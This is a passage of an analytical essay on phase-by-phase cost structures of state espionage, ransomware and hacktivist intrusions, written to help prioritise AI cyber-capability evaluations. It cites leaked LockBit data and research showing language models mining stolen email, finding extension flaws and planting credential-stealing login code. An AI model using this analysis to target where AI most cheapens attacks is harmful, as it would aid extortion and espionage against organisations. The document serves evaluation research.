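# How costs differ by phase in state espionage, ransomware and hacktivist operations, and what this means for assessing AI cyber capabilities

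## Three kinds of attacker, the phases of an intrusion and what counts as cost

A cyber operation is an attempt to break into or disrupt someone else's computer systems. It runs through several phases, from choosing a target to achieving the attacker's goal, and each phase has a cost. Most of the public record concerns three kinds of attacker: states that spy, criminal crews that lock or steal data and demand a ransom, and hacktivists, who attack for a political cause. They spend their effort on different phases, so an AI system that lowers the cost of one phase helps some of them more than others. Knowing which attacker gains most from a given improvement would help evaluators decide which dangerous cyber skills to test AI models for first.

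In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is a steep fall in the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill. They call this the cost collapse argument. For example, finding a previously unknown software flaw can take an expert months, and if AI does part of that work, groups that could never afford it may start doing it. But the argument applies only to attackers whom that stage was holding back. A group that takes websites offline by flooding them with traffic doesn't need an unknown flaw, so making one cheaper to find helps it little.

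### What each attacker wants

An espionage operation succeeds when useful information reaches the service that ordered it, preferably for years and without the victim finding out. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the Google-owned firm's investigations of break-ins during 2025, gives a median dwell time (the time an intruder spends inside a network before someone notices) of 122 days for espionage, compared with 14 days for all cases together. Neither figure includes intrusions that nobody has found, so the real figure for espionage is presumably higher.

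States also break into networks so that they can disrupt them later, in a crisis or a war. This is called pre-positioning, and for most of the operation it looks just like spying. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, from the team that protects the EU's institutions, counts the two as a single motive, at 38% of recorded activity. Their costs should differ, though, so an average of the two would fit neither. A spy has to extract data repeatedly and pay people to read it. An operator who is pre-positioning has to learn how the target's systems work, and then needs access that still functions when the attack is ordered and a means of doing damage that will work the first time.

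A ransomware crew succeeds when the victim pays. It wants to go unnoticed until it reaches the systems that matter, and then it has to reveal itself to demand the ransom. Attackers told the victim about the intrusion in 44% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated, compared with 14% of all its cases.

For hacktivists publicity is the goal. Their usual method is the denial-of-service attack, the flood of traffic mentioned above, and technically it often achieves very little: of the attacks of this type that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, counted, only 2% disrupted a service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*. A hacktivist group may not regard the other 98% as failures. A claim of responsibility that newspapers repeat can be worth as much to it as an hour of downtime. (Some supposed hacktivists are state agencies in disguise,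 which complicates all of this.)

### The phases of an intrusion

The best-known way to divide an operation into phases is the kill chain, which comes from US military targeting doctrine. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written at the defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted it to computer intrusions for use by defenders. An intruder has to complete all seven stages in order, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the operation.

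The main alternative is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Its top-level categories are tactics, which are the attacker's goals at a given moment, such as stealing passwords. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that tactics are more detailed than kill chain stages and have no fixed order, and that an intrusion need not include all of them. The table sets the two side by side, but the pairing is rough because stealth, for example, matters throughout an intrusion.

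| Kill chain stage | What the intruder does | Nearest ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | Reconnaissance |
| Weaponization | Joins code that abuses a software flaw to a remote-control program, in a form ready to send | Resource Development |
| Delivery | Gets the package to the target, for instance by email, website or USB stick | Initial Access |
| Exploitation | Sets the code off, through a flaw or by tricking a user | Initial Access, Execution |
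| Installation | Plants a backdoor so as to keep a way in | Persistence |
| Command and control | Opens a channel between the infected machine and an outside server | Command and Control |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines | Privilege Escalation, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Exfiltration, Impact |

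Much of the literature uses 14 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 15, because in April MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth (hiding and looking normal) and Defense Impairment (breaking the security tools themselves). The split helps in comparing attackers, because a spy has strong reasons to prefer Stealth, while a crew that plans to reveal itself within days can accept Defense Impairment. Studies from before the change cannot separate the two.

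Nine of the fifteen tactics fall in the last row, but even they don't cover everything that happens at that stage. Hutchins and colleagues describe the typical final objective as collecting, encrypting and extracting data. After that, an intelligence service still has to sort, translate and analyse what it took, which is called collection triage. A ransomware crew still has to negotiate and threaten publication, and a hacktivist still has to attract attention. Most of this work takes place outside the victim's network, and none of MITRE's one-line definitions of the tactics mentions it. When Rodriguez and colleagues sorted real attempts to misuse AI by stage, they put both the search for sensitive documents in large data stores and the automated theft of email under actions on objectives. Searching the documents is an analyst's job and stealing the email is an intruder's, and an attacker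 could easily be short of one but not the other. A comparison of costs therefore has to split that stage into theft or damage, triage, extortion and publicity.

### Cost and phase shares

An attacker's costs are labour, money, skill and exposure to detection. Skill is listed separately from labour because a month of a beginner's time may not replace a day of a specialist's. Rodriguez and colleagues use a similar list (time, effort, knowledge and scalability) and concede that putting numbers on these is subjective and depends on context.

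Exposure is unlike the other costs, but it can still be given a dollar value. Hutchins and colleagues point out that intruders must reuse their tools and servers for an intrusion to be economical. A defender who learns to recognise a tool therefore damages every other operation that relies on it. If a phase carries a 10% chance of exposing a toolkit that would cost $200,000 to replace, the expected cost is $20,000. Arrest or a diplomatic row would add to that, but by an amount that is much harder to estimate.

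An attacker incurs fixed costs once, for example by building malware or buying a software flaw. Other costs recur with each victim, such as studying an unfamiliar network or negotiating a ransom. Continuing costs last as long as the access does, and include paying for servers and replacing a backdoor that a routine update has removed. Confusing these types can make an estimate badly misleading. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) gives the example of an analyst who estimates that an attack through the Chrome browser costs $500,000, because that is the price of buying or developing the flaw it needs. One more operation costs far less for a state that already has such capabilities in stock. Working out how costs change with the number of victims requires an economic model, but any figure for a phase should at least come with a note on whether it includes fixed costs.

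With costs in a common unit, the share of phase *i* is its cost divided by the cost of all phases together:

$$s_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

The full set of shares is the operation's phase cost profile. In an invented example, two operations cost $100,000 each. A ransomware crew spends 50% on getting in, 20% on working inside the network and 30% on extortion. An espionage team spends 20% on getting in, 50% on working inside the network unseen and 30% on analysing what it steals. If AI halves the cost of getting in, the crew's total falls to $75,000, a saving of 25%, while the espionage team's falls to $90,000, a saving of 10%. In general, cutting the cost of phase *i* by a fraction *r* saves *r* × *s<sub>i</sub>* of the total, so even making a phase free saves no more than its share. The cut also changes the profile, making extortion the crew's largest expense at 40% of its spending, so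 the next improvement in AI would help the crew most there.

A phase's share of the cost can hide how often that phase fails. The crew's $50,000 might cover ten attempts at $5,000 each, only one of which works. An AI tool that doubled the success rate without changing the cost per attempt would halve the cost of getting in. The formula also doesn't apply to an attacker who cannot carry out some phase at any price, because the operation never happens. A bottleneck is therefore best understood as a phase that either takes a large share of the cost or limits how many attacks succeed.

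### Threat models, uplift and tiers of attacker

To test any of this, an assessor needs a threat model, which specifies the attacker, target and method to be assessed. One example is a ransomware crew that enters a regional hospital's network with stolen passwords; "cyberattacks" is too broad to be a threat model. The assessor can use the threat model to identify sub-capabilities, which are skills that belong to one phase and can be tested separately, such as finding the administrators' accounts in an unfamiliar network. Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's success, speed, volume or reach that comes from using AI.

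Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where more people become able to mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attacks come faster and in greater numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides uplift into three kinds: efficacy uplift (an attack is more likely to succeed), volume uplift (the attacker can launch more attacks) and target uplift (the attacker can reach larger, richer or better-defended victims). The second scheme is well suited to comparing attackers, because a crew that will take money from anyone can turn extra volume into income, while a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry probably does not benefit in the same way.

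Attackers also differ in sheer resources, and for that RAND's report supplies a scale of five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint in full. Each tier covers operations roughly comparable to the following, or less capable:

- OC1, amateur attempts: one person with limited professional experience spends several days and up to $1,000, with no infrastructure in place beforehand.
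- OC2, professional opportunistic efforts: one broadly capable person spends several weeks and up to $10,000, using infrastructure of their own.
- OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats: ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million with major infrastructure behind them, or an insider with far fewer resources abuses the access they already have.
- OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions: a hundred people from various professions, human intelligence among them, spend a year and up to $10 million, with vast infrastructure and the legal cover and interception powers of a state.
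- OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions: a thousand people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge spend years and up to $1 billion, with access that a state has built up over decades.

The tiers rank individual operations rather than the groups that run them, so a capable group that launches a low-priority attack on many targets is running an OC2 operation. The budgets cover only the specific operation. An OC4 operation's $10 million therefore excludes the infrastructure the team starts with, which for a state may be the larger expense. The tiers also don't specify a motive. RAND's examples put famous criminal groups at OC3 and many state-sponsored ones at OC4, and they don't include hacktivists. Two operations in the same tier can have quite different costs in each phase, so an assessor can't tell from the tier alone which phase to test.

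### A common summary, and the evidence for testing it

Security professionals commonly say that states put their effort into tools, stealth and persistence; ransomware crews into access, movement through the network and extortion; and hacktivists into picking targets and getting publicity. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes much of this pattern in Mandiant's casework, where criminals optimised for immediate impact and for preventing victims from recovering, while espionage groups optimised for extreme persistence.

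That summary describes how attackers behave, which is an uncertain guide to their costs. Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders plant on network appliances, averaged 393 days of dwell time. Such appliances typically cannot run monitoring software, so a long stay may take little effort once the backdoor is in place. Stealth is also not unique to states, as Mandiant finds both criminals and spies using legitimate tools and built-in functions to avoid notice. In 30% of ransomware cases, access, supposedly the great expense of ransomware, came through an earlier compromise, often the work of a different group. The median time from a first break-in to its hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which suggests that the two groups had arranged it in advance. A crew that gets its access this way may pay a fee or a share of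 the ransom and do hardly any work to get in. The summary also omits what states spend on reading the material they steal.

Evidence on these points comes from economic models, leaked criminal records, incident investigations, contracts, court papers, counts of public attacks and expert estimates. For AI, it also comes from reports of real misuse and from controlled tests. Attackers' own accounts are rare because criminals would incriminate themselves and intelligence services classify what they do. Hutchins and colleagues note that most detected intrusions reveal only a single phase at first. An organisation that keeps its logs for the standard 90 days cannot reconstruct how someone got in more than a year ago. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The figures that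 are published vary with the source. Hacktivists made up 79% of attacks in ENISA's figures and espionage 7%, whereas 41% of the groups of activity that Mandiant tracked in 2025 were after money and 16% were spying. Organisations probably seldom call in Mandiant when hacktivists take their website down for ten minutes, so its figures may undercount such attacks.

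## Economic models: what one more victim costs

Economists can work out how the cost of an attack should change as the number of victims grows, even without seeing attackers' accounts. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) tried to explain why only a small fraction of internet users came to harm each year, when close to two billion people were online and many neglected basic precautions. Herley argued that most of them were not worth an attacker's time.

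### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

Herley writes *C*(*N*) for the cost of attacking *N* users. The reward is

$$R(N) = N \times Y \times \bar{V}$$

where *Y*, the yield, is the fraction of attacked users who become victims, and *V̄* is the average value the attacker extracts from each of them. Profit is *R*(*N*) − *C*(*N*). In a scalable attack the cost barely depends on the number of users. Ten million phishing emails cost hardly more to send than five million, so *C*(2*N*) is much less than 2*C*(*N*). A targeted attack takes effort for each user, so *C*(2*N*) = 2*C*(*N*).

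One of Herley's examples is a spam campaign of 350 million emails that brought in $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, each email cost less than a thousandth of a cent. Someone who instead spends an hour on each target, at the minimum wage, reaches 386 people for the same money. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many. With *s* for the scalable attacker and *t* for the targeted one, the targeted attacker catches up only if

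$$\frac{Y_t}{Y_s} \times \frac{\bar{V}_t}{\bar{V}_s} \ge \frac{N_s}{N_t}$$

Personalised messages raise the yield, but not nearly enough to offset the extra cost of each target. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing and 72% for a personalised version, 4.5 times as many. If targeted attackers had no other advantage in yield, each of their victims would still have to be worth about 200,000 times as much as a spammer's.

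A targeted attacker therefore needs a few people to hold most of the value, and she needs to be able to tell from outside who they are. Wealth is concentrated this way, since fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. Identifying the valuable targets is harder, because a company's accounts may show its revenue but not whether it would pay a ransom.

### The cost of finding a victim

Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), treats wrong guesses about whom to attack as a cost. Suppose that *M* out of *N* users are viable, meaning that an attack on them brings a net gain *G*. An attack on anyone else loses the cost of the attempt, *a*. The density of viable targets is *d* = *M*/*N*, and attacking everyone pays only if

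$$d > \frac{a}{G + a}$$

If 1% of users are viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times the cost of an attempt.

When attacking everyone isn't profitable, the attacker has to choose targets, which gets harder as viable ones get rarer. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in nine times the cost of an attempt, and the attacker can tell a viable target from a non-viable one 90% of the time. If the share of viable targets then falls from one in 10 to one in 100, the number of victims falls by a factor of 24, because the attacker has to skip many viable targets to avoid wasting effort on the rest. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds that if one target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, he must find features that are 500 times as common among viable targets as among others. He can learn these features only from his past victims,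 and he has few of them.

Even an attack that is profitable on average can bankrupt a small operator. At $20 an attempt and one success per thousand attempts, an attacker with $10,000 has a 60% chance of running out of money before the first victim. The burden of failed attempts also explains why email scammers mention Nigeria. Sending the email is almost free, but corresponding with the people who answer takes work, so the scammers use a story that most readers recognise as a scam and only the most gullible answer.

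Criminals who get in must also turn their access into money. Herley's example is the theft of bank passwords. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves needed "money mules", people who receive the money and send it on by a route that nobody can reverse. Each mule could be used for only one or two transfers, so the thieves were limited by how many mules they could recruit, and cheaper password theft would have helped them little. A hacktivist who only wants to deface a website doesn't have this problem, because once he is in, he only has to get people to notice.

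### A worked example

The simplest way to put fixed and recurring costs together is

$$C(N) = F + cN$$

where *F* is the fixed cost of setting up the operation and *c* is the marginal cost per victim, the extra cost of attacking one more. The average cost is *F*/*N* + *c*, which falls towards *c* as *N* grows but never below it. The figures in the table are invented. The mass exploiter uses one software flaw against every organisation that runs the software, and the affiliate breaks into networks one at a time with a ransomware operator's tools.

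| | Mass exploiter | Ransomware affiliate | Espionage team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation (*F*) | $500,000 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Getting in, per victim | $100 | $4,000 | $100,000 |
| Working inside the network, per victim | $100 | $8,000 | $200,000 |
| Extortion or collection triage, per victim | $800 | $8,000 | $200,000 |
| Marginal cost per victim (*c*) | $1,000 | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Average cost with 1 victim | $501,000 | $30,000 | $1,500,000 |
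| Average cost with 10 victims | $51,000 | $21,000 | $600,000 |
| Average cost with 100 victims | $6,000 | $20,100 | $510,000 |
| Share of preparation with 1, 10 and 100 victims | 99.8%, 98%, 83% | 33%, 5%, 0.5% | 67%, 17%, 2% |
| Share of extortion or triage with 1, 10 and 100 victims | 0.2%, 2%, 13% | 27%, 38%, 40% | 13%, 33%, 39% |

The mass exploiter starts with far higher costs than the affiliate, but its cost per victim is lower from the 26th victim on. A real example of low marginal cost is the criminal group Cl0p, which stole data from many organisations through a flaw in the MOVEit file-transfer program.

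How an operation's costs divide between phases therefore depends on the number of victims. An AI system that halves the mass exploiter's preparation costs saves 49% of the total with ten victims, but only 17% with 1,000. With 1,000 victims, halving the cost of extortion would save 27%. The affiliate's cost profile hardly changes after the tenth victim.

The two kinds of cost also affect different decisions. *F* determines whether the operation is worth starting, and *c* determines which victims are worth adding to it. If one victim in four pays, the affiliate needs more than $80,000 from each payer to cover the $20,000 spent per victim. If AI cuts *c* to $5,000, $20,000 is enough, and much smaller firms become worth attacking. (One in four is invented too; a real figure would have to come from payment records, such as those leaked from ransomware groups.)

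Cost does not always rise in a straight line with the number of victims. Scalable attacks are conspicuous, so later victims may have had time to install a fix, which raises *c*. Cost can also jump. *Attack Once, Compromise All?* (Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade, 2026) compares two systems for establishing whose encryption key is whose. In one, everybody relies on a central authority, and an attacker who obtains its secret key can affect everyone at once. In the other, participants vouch for each other, and stealing the key of the best-connected member directly affects about 2.4% of them. The cost of attacking the central authority is almost all fixed, so an average cost per victim is meaningless without knowing how many people rely on that authority.

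### Why states fit the model poorly

The attacker in Herley's model can abandon a target. A criminal who finds one hospital too well defended can try another, but a team ordered to read one ministry's email has no substitute, so its task sets *N* in advance. Bellovin's *The Economics of Cyberwar* gives the example of Stuxnet, the malware that attacked a uranium centrifuge plant. It used four previously unknown software flaws and depended on precise knowledge of the plant's network. A profit-seeking attacker would probably have switched to an easier target long before resorting to a fourth flaw.

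A state's gains also have no market price. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) contrasts a profit-maximiser, who spreads attacks across soft targets, with a "nearly cost-insensitive" state actor that is pre-positioning for disruption. That description may fit a few top-priority operations, but it seems too strong for espionage in general. Agencies have budgets and a limited number of skilled people, and Bellovin points out that long-term involvement with targets is expensive, especially when there are many.

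Being caught also has a political cost. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a model of attacks on mobile networks, subtracts an expected cost of attribution or retaliation from the attacker's payoff, separately from the fixed cost of development. Suppose the espionage team in the table attacks one target for $1.5 million, with a 20% risk of an exposure that its government would pay $10 million to avoid. The expected cost of exposure is $2 million, more than the operation itself. AI that halved the cost of every phase would reduce the combined cost by only 21%. It could even leave the team worse off if the cheaper methods were easier to detect.

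An unprofitable target is not necessarily safe from a state intelligence service, but the distinction between fixed and marginal cost still applies, because it doesn't depend on profit. A service with 100 operators that needs two for each target can watch 50 targets, however rich its government is. If the staff time per target halves, it can watch 100. Herley's argument about density also applies, but to a later phase. The team knows which ministry to attack, but perhaps only one stolen document in 10,000 matters, and every useless document an analyst reads is a wasted attempt in Herley's sense.

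### When tailoring becomes cheap

Herley's results depend on how much human attention costs. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) illustrates this with passwords based on a dog's name. An attacker who knows the name may occasionally get into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, remove this limit. Attackers used to choose between putting a lot of effort into one valuable target and using the same crude attack on millions. A language model that can read each victim's files and adapt the attack to them could let attackers do both. The paper's economic model resembles the one above: the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the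 cost of finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack. AI could raise the profit per victim by tailoring the extortion. It could also lower the cost of finding flaws enough to make rarely used software worth attacking.

The researchers used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, as a stand-in for stolen data. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and about three in ten of its hits were wrong. A language model found more than 600, with fewer than one in twenty wrong. The tool cost $1.50 to run and the model $60 to $100. A stronger model read each employee's correspondence as a whole and found that one of them was having an affair with a colleague, which no search for passwords or card numbers would reveal. Using the stronger model on the full collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

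To test the search for flaws, the researchers gave a model the code of 200 Chrome browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported flaws in 54 of them, of which 19 were real and three were severe. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw, but the researchers had to check all 54 reports by hand. At half an hour per report and $50 an hour, that would add $1,350, five times the cost of the model. In a third experiment, an AI agent controlled five web servers, each built differently. It altered the login code on all five to pass on users' passwords, but failed to restart one server. A human programmer could easily do the same, but the new finding is that one set of instructions worked on all five servers.

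These are small demonstrations, and one of them shows that Herley's density problem persists. The researchers had a model search a million images from the web for sensitive financial information and found 12. At their estimate of one cent per image, each useful find costs about $830.

Carlini and colleagues judged that all their attacks were still too expensive to be profitable in 2025, but expected this to change soon because the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold in three years. A few months later, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) estimated that a full run of an AI-directed ransomware prototype cost about $0.70, counting only the use of the model. If AI did all the affiliate's work inside the network for a dollar, the marginal cost in the table would fall from $20,000 to about $12,000, and extortion would make up two thirds of it.

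The paper leaves states aside because, it argues, they already have all the resources they need and models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. The second reason is out of date. *Offense at Scale* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive skills, describes models solving tasks that until recently needed a specialist. The first reason overlooks triage, where the paper's own experiments suggest that models could help states. When the researchers translated a sample of documents into other languages, the conventional tool found 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, less than a tenth of its result in English, while the model's count varied by about 6% between languages. In 83,741 scanned pages about the Kennedy assassination, the model found 708 genuine social security numbers and the conventional method found 142. Intelligence analysts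 need to search poor scans in many languages far more than extortionists do. However, social security numbers have a known format, so finding them is easier than judging whether a diplomatic memo matters.

### What more and better defences change

All these models hold the defender still. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for the same annual workshop at which Herley presented his in 2010, asks what happens when both sides scale up. Today's automated attacks mostly repeat one technique, so against a given target they tend to all fail or all succeed. AI could make every attempt different. Suppose a target has *n* layers of defence, each of which fails against a given attempt with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts gets through every layer is

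$$L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N$$

Because *p<sup>n</sup>* shrinks exponentially as layers are added, a few more layers can offset a large increase in attacks. In Lohn's example, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the risk of a breach to one in a thousand against five attacks. By the same formula, 20 layers would keep the same risk against more than 20,000 attacks, and 30 layers against about 100 million.

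Lohn also models attackers who learn from failure, who are more dangerous. Once an attacker breaks a layer, it stays broken for that attacker, but every attempt risks detection, after which the defender repairs everything. With 15 layers that each take an average of 20 attempts to break and a 5% chance of detection per attempt, the chance that any of 100,000 such attackers gets through all the layers is below 5%. Doubling the number of layers cuts this to around one in a hundred million.

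The result depends on the layers being separate, but one stolen administrator's password may open several of them. Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, and he notes that a service exposed directly to the internet may have few layers. He asks whether one particular target withstands attack, whereas a mass exploiter doesn't care which targets it breaches. If 1,000 organisations have two such layers each, a single attempt on each organisation breaches about 185 of them.

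Many organisations may well be in that position. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication. They argue that such firms have been fairly safe because there were too few skilled attackers to bother with them. Irregular calls this condition attacker scarcity, and cheaper attacks would end it.

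AI can also make defence cheaper. Developers can use it to find flaws before release, and Bellovin points out that defence scales well, since one well-written web server program can run on millions of computers. But while a fix only has to be written once, every organisation has to pay to install it, and AI may do little to reduce that cost where nobody is responsible for updates. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 result by Garfinkel and Dafoe that extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when both invest little and the defender when both invest a lot. AI may therefore benefit well-staffed companies but leave small firms more exposed, which would help mass exploiters and ransomware crews more than spies with well-defended targets. Spies would gain most in the triage of stolen data, because the data has already left the victim's network and its defences can no longer protect it.

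## Leaked ransomware records: who does the work and who gets the money

Between 2022 and 2025, leakers published internal records of the large ransomware groups Conti, Black Basta and LockBit. These records provide some real figures to compare with the invented ones in the worked example, where an affiliate spent $20,000 per victim and one victim in four paid. They cover wages, negotiations and payments but contain almost nothing about how many hours anyone spent inside a victim's network, so they are better evidence of income than of cost.

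### The division of labour

Most large ransomware groups work as a service. An operator supplies the malware and infrastructure, and affiliates use them to attack. Many affiliates buy network access from an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells entry to others.

| Role | Work | Phases | Usual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Writes the malware, runs the negotiation and leak sites, holds the decryption keys | Weaponization, part of extortion | About 20% of the ransom |
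| Initial access broker | Breaks in or collects stolen passwords, then sells the access | Delivery and exploitation | A fixed price per network |
| Affiliate | Chooses victims, gets in or buys access, moves through the network, steals data, runs the malware | Reconnaissance through to theft and damage | About 80% of the ransom |
| Negotiator | Sets the demand and bargains with the victim | Extortion | A wage, or part of the affiliate's share |

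One person may fill several of these roles. LockBit's affiliates did their own negotiating, for example, while Conti had staff for it.

According to *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, a study of LockBit's records by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, the affiliate normally gets 80% of the ransom and the operator 20%, but the split varies with the group, the victim's revenue and the size of the ransom. In most programmes the victim pays the operator, and affiliates have to trust the operator to pass on their share. LockBit attracted affiliates by having victims pay the affiliate, who then sends 20% to the operator. In *Inside LockBit*, Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) traced the money from 19 payment addresses and found that in 16 cases 19% to 20% went on to an address belonging to LockBit.

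LockBit's operator keeps the decryption tool until he receives his commission, so an affiliate who has collected a ransom can't keep all of it and still give the victim what they paid for. This is slow, and Gray and colleagues found that even a free test decryption often took several hours, or until the next day if the administrator was offline. The Swiss security firm Compass Security put the median time from a victim's first contact to receiving the tool at 94 hours. Withholding the tool also doesn't work against an affiliate who only threatens to publish stolen data. The security company Forescout found two negotiations that seem to have moved off LockBit's platform, probably to avoid the commission.

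With the commission included, the affiliate in the worked example needs a ransom of $100,000 from each payer to break even, instead of $80,000.

### Wages at Conti and target research at Black Basta

Conti's internal messages leaked in February 2022, after the group declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They show a group organized much like a normal company, with programmers, testers, system administrators, recruiters and negotiators, as well as the people who broke into networks. Ordinary staff earned roughly $1,000 to $2,000 a month.

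That is a little below the figure of about $30,000 a year that Murray and colleagues use for a Russian cyber expert. They compare it with a 2021 estimate that some ransomware groups cost at least $100,000 a month to run. Ten such experts would cost $25,000 a month, leaving $75,000 for servers, tools and access. Murray and colleagues doubt that the $100,000 estimate is very useful, because it is unclear from the source whether it describes an operator, an affiliate or a group that does everything itself.

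Conti paid wages, so it had to cover labour costs whether or not anyone paid a ransom. LockBit's affiliates received no wage and bore their own losses. AI that replaced a programmer would therefore have saved Conti a salary immediately, but it would have made little difference to LockBit's affiliates, who got their malware from the operator.

Black Basta's chats, about 200,000 messages from September 2023 to September 2024, leaked in February 2025. They contain hundreds of links to company profiles on ZoomInfo, a business directory that lists revenue. With a directory like this, attackers can do part of the target selection in Herley's model with little effort.

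### The LockBit panel

LockBit's records are the most useful of the three because they link attacks to payments. In February 2024 an international police operation called Cronos took over the group's servers. LockBit relaunched that December with LockBit 4.0 and a web panel that anyone could join for $777. On 7 May 2025 an unknown hacker published the panel's database, which covers 132 days, from 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025.

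The leaked records list 75 users, including two accounts run by the administrator. Of these users, 54 made at least one build, a copy of the malware customised for a particular target. Only 35 negotiated with a victim, and ten earned anything. Gray and colleagues traced 18 ransom payments. They could find only $9,449 in entry fee payments, though the administrator had boasted on a criminal forum of $100,000 a month.

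Gray and colleagues regard breaking in as a serious bottleneck. Affiliates made 1,183 builds, and only 156 (13%) led to a compromised victim. But affiliates often made several builds for one target, and Forescout counts only about 550 real targets. The success rate per target is between 21% and 28%, depending on which victims one accepts as genuine. Even that may be too low, because the database probably misses organisations that restored their files from backups and never opened the link in the ransom note.

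The database also has timestamps, which are its closest record of how long the work takes. Half of the successful builds reached a victim within 3.7 days of being made. That interval probably covers only the last part of the intrusion, since an affiliate enters the victim's name when making the build and may well be inside the network by then.

### How many victims paid

Gray and colleagues report a payment rate of 11.5%. Others who analysed the same database report rates from 8% upwards. The rates differ mostly because the analysts disagree about what counts as a victim. The other counts in the table come from Trellix's *Inside the LockBit's Admin Panel Leak* and Vojtáš's *Ransomware Inc. The Business Model Behind LockBit's Millions* (2025).

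| What counts as a victim | Victims | Payments | Payment rate | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry in the victim list | 246 | 19 | 7.7% | Vojtáš |
| Every chat | 208 | 16 | 7.7% | Compass Security |
| Entries linked to a build | 156 | 18 | 11.5% | Gray and colleagues |
| Organisations confirmed as victims | 118 | 18 | 15.3% | Gray and colleagues |
| Chats in which the victim made contact | 97 | 16 | 16.5% | Compass Security |
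| Organisations that negotiated | 103 | 18 | 17.5% | Trellix |
| Victims who negotiated after a ransom demand | 81 | 18 | 22.2% | Gray and colleagues |

The first two rows include tests, duplicates and chats in which nobody replied, so they understate the payment rate. The last row leaves out victims who ignored the attackers, so it overstates the rate. The 118 confirmed organisations seem the best denominator for an affiliate's income per victim. The number of payments is also uncertain, though less so, because Trellix reports 18 but lists 19, one of which has no matching commission.

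The comparison with the earlier LockBit 3.0 is much weaker. Gray and colleagues say that 54.1% of its compromised victims paid, which would make 11.5% a 4.7-fold fall. But the 54.1% is a share of affiliates, not victims. It comes from figures in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, a 2024 announcement by the National Crime Agency, the British police agency that led Operation Cronos. Of the 194 affiliates the agency identified, 148 built attacks and 119 negotiated, and 39 of those 119 apparently never received a ransom. That leaves 80 who were paid at least once, which is 54.1% of the 148 who built attacks.

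The figure is therefore a share of affiliates, not of attacks. One affiliate who built 127 attacks and entered 50 negotiations still counts once. The number of attacks was far higher than 148. The agency found that more than 7,000 were built between June 2022 and February 2024, and that at least 2,110 victims negotiated.

Gray and colleagues also report that ten of the 54 LockBit 4.0 affiliates who made builds were paid (18.5%). On this measure, the share fell about threefold. Part of the fall may reflect a shorter period, since LockBit 4.0's affiliates had 132 days to collect a first ransom and their predecessors had up to 20 months.

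Nobody has published the share of LockBit 3.0's victims who paid. *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle* (Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues, 2025) tracked the group's leak site for 532 days. Of the victims listed with a countdown, 8.5% disappeared from the site before LockBit published their data, which suggests they settled. But organisations that paid quickly would never have been listed, so the overall payment rate was presumably higher.

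### What an affiliate could expect to earn

Vojtáš puts the ransoms at 24.8 bitcoin in total. Trellix values a bitcoin at $92,000, the average from 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025, which makes the total about $2.28 million. With 80% going to the affiliates and 118 confirmed victims, the expected income per victim is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 24.8 \times 92{,}000}{118} \approx 15{,}500 \text{ dollars}$$

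One payment accounts for most of this. A Swiss IT provider, whose attacker claimed to have encrypted and stolen the data of 24 of its customers as well, paid 21.1 bitcoin (about $2 million). Without it, 3.7 bitcoin and 117 victims remain:

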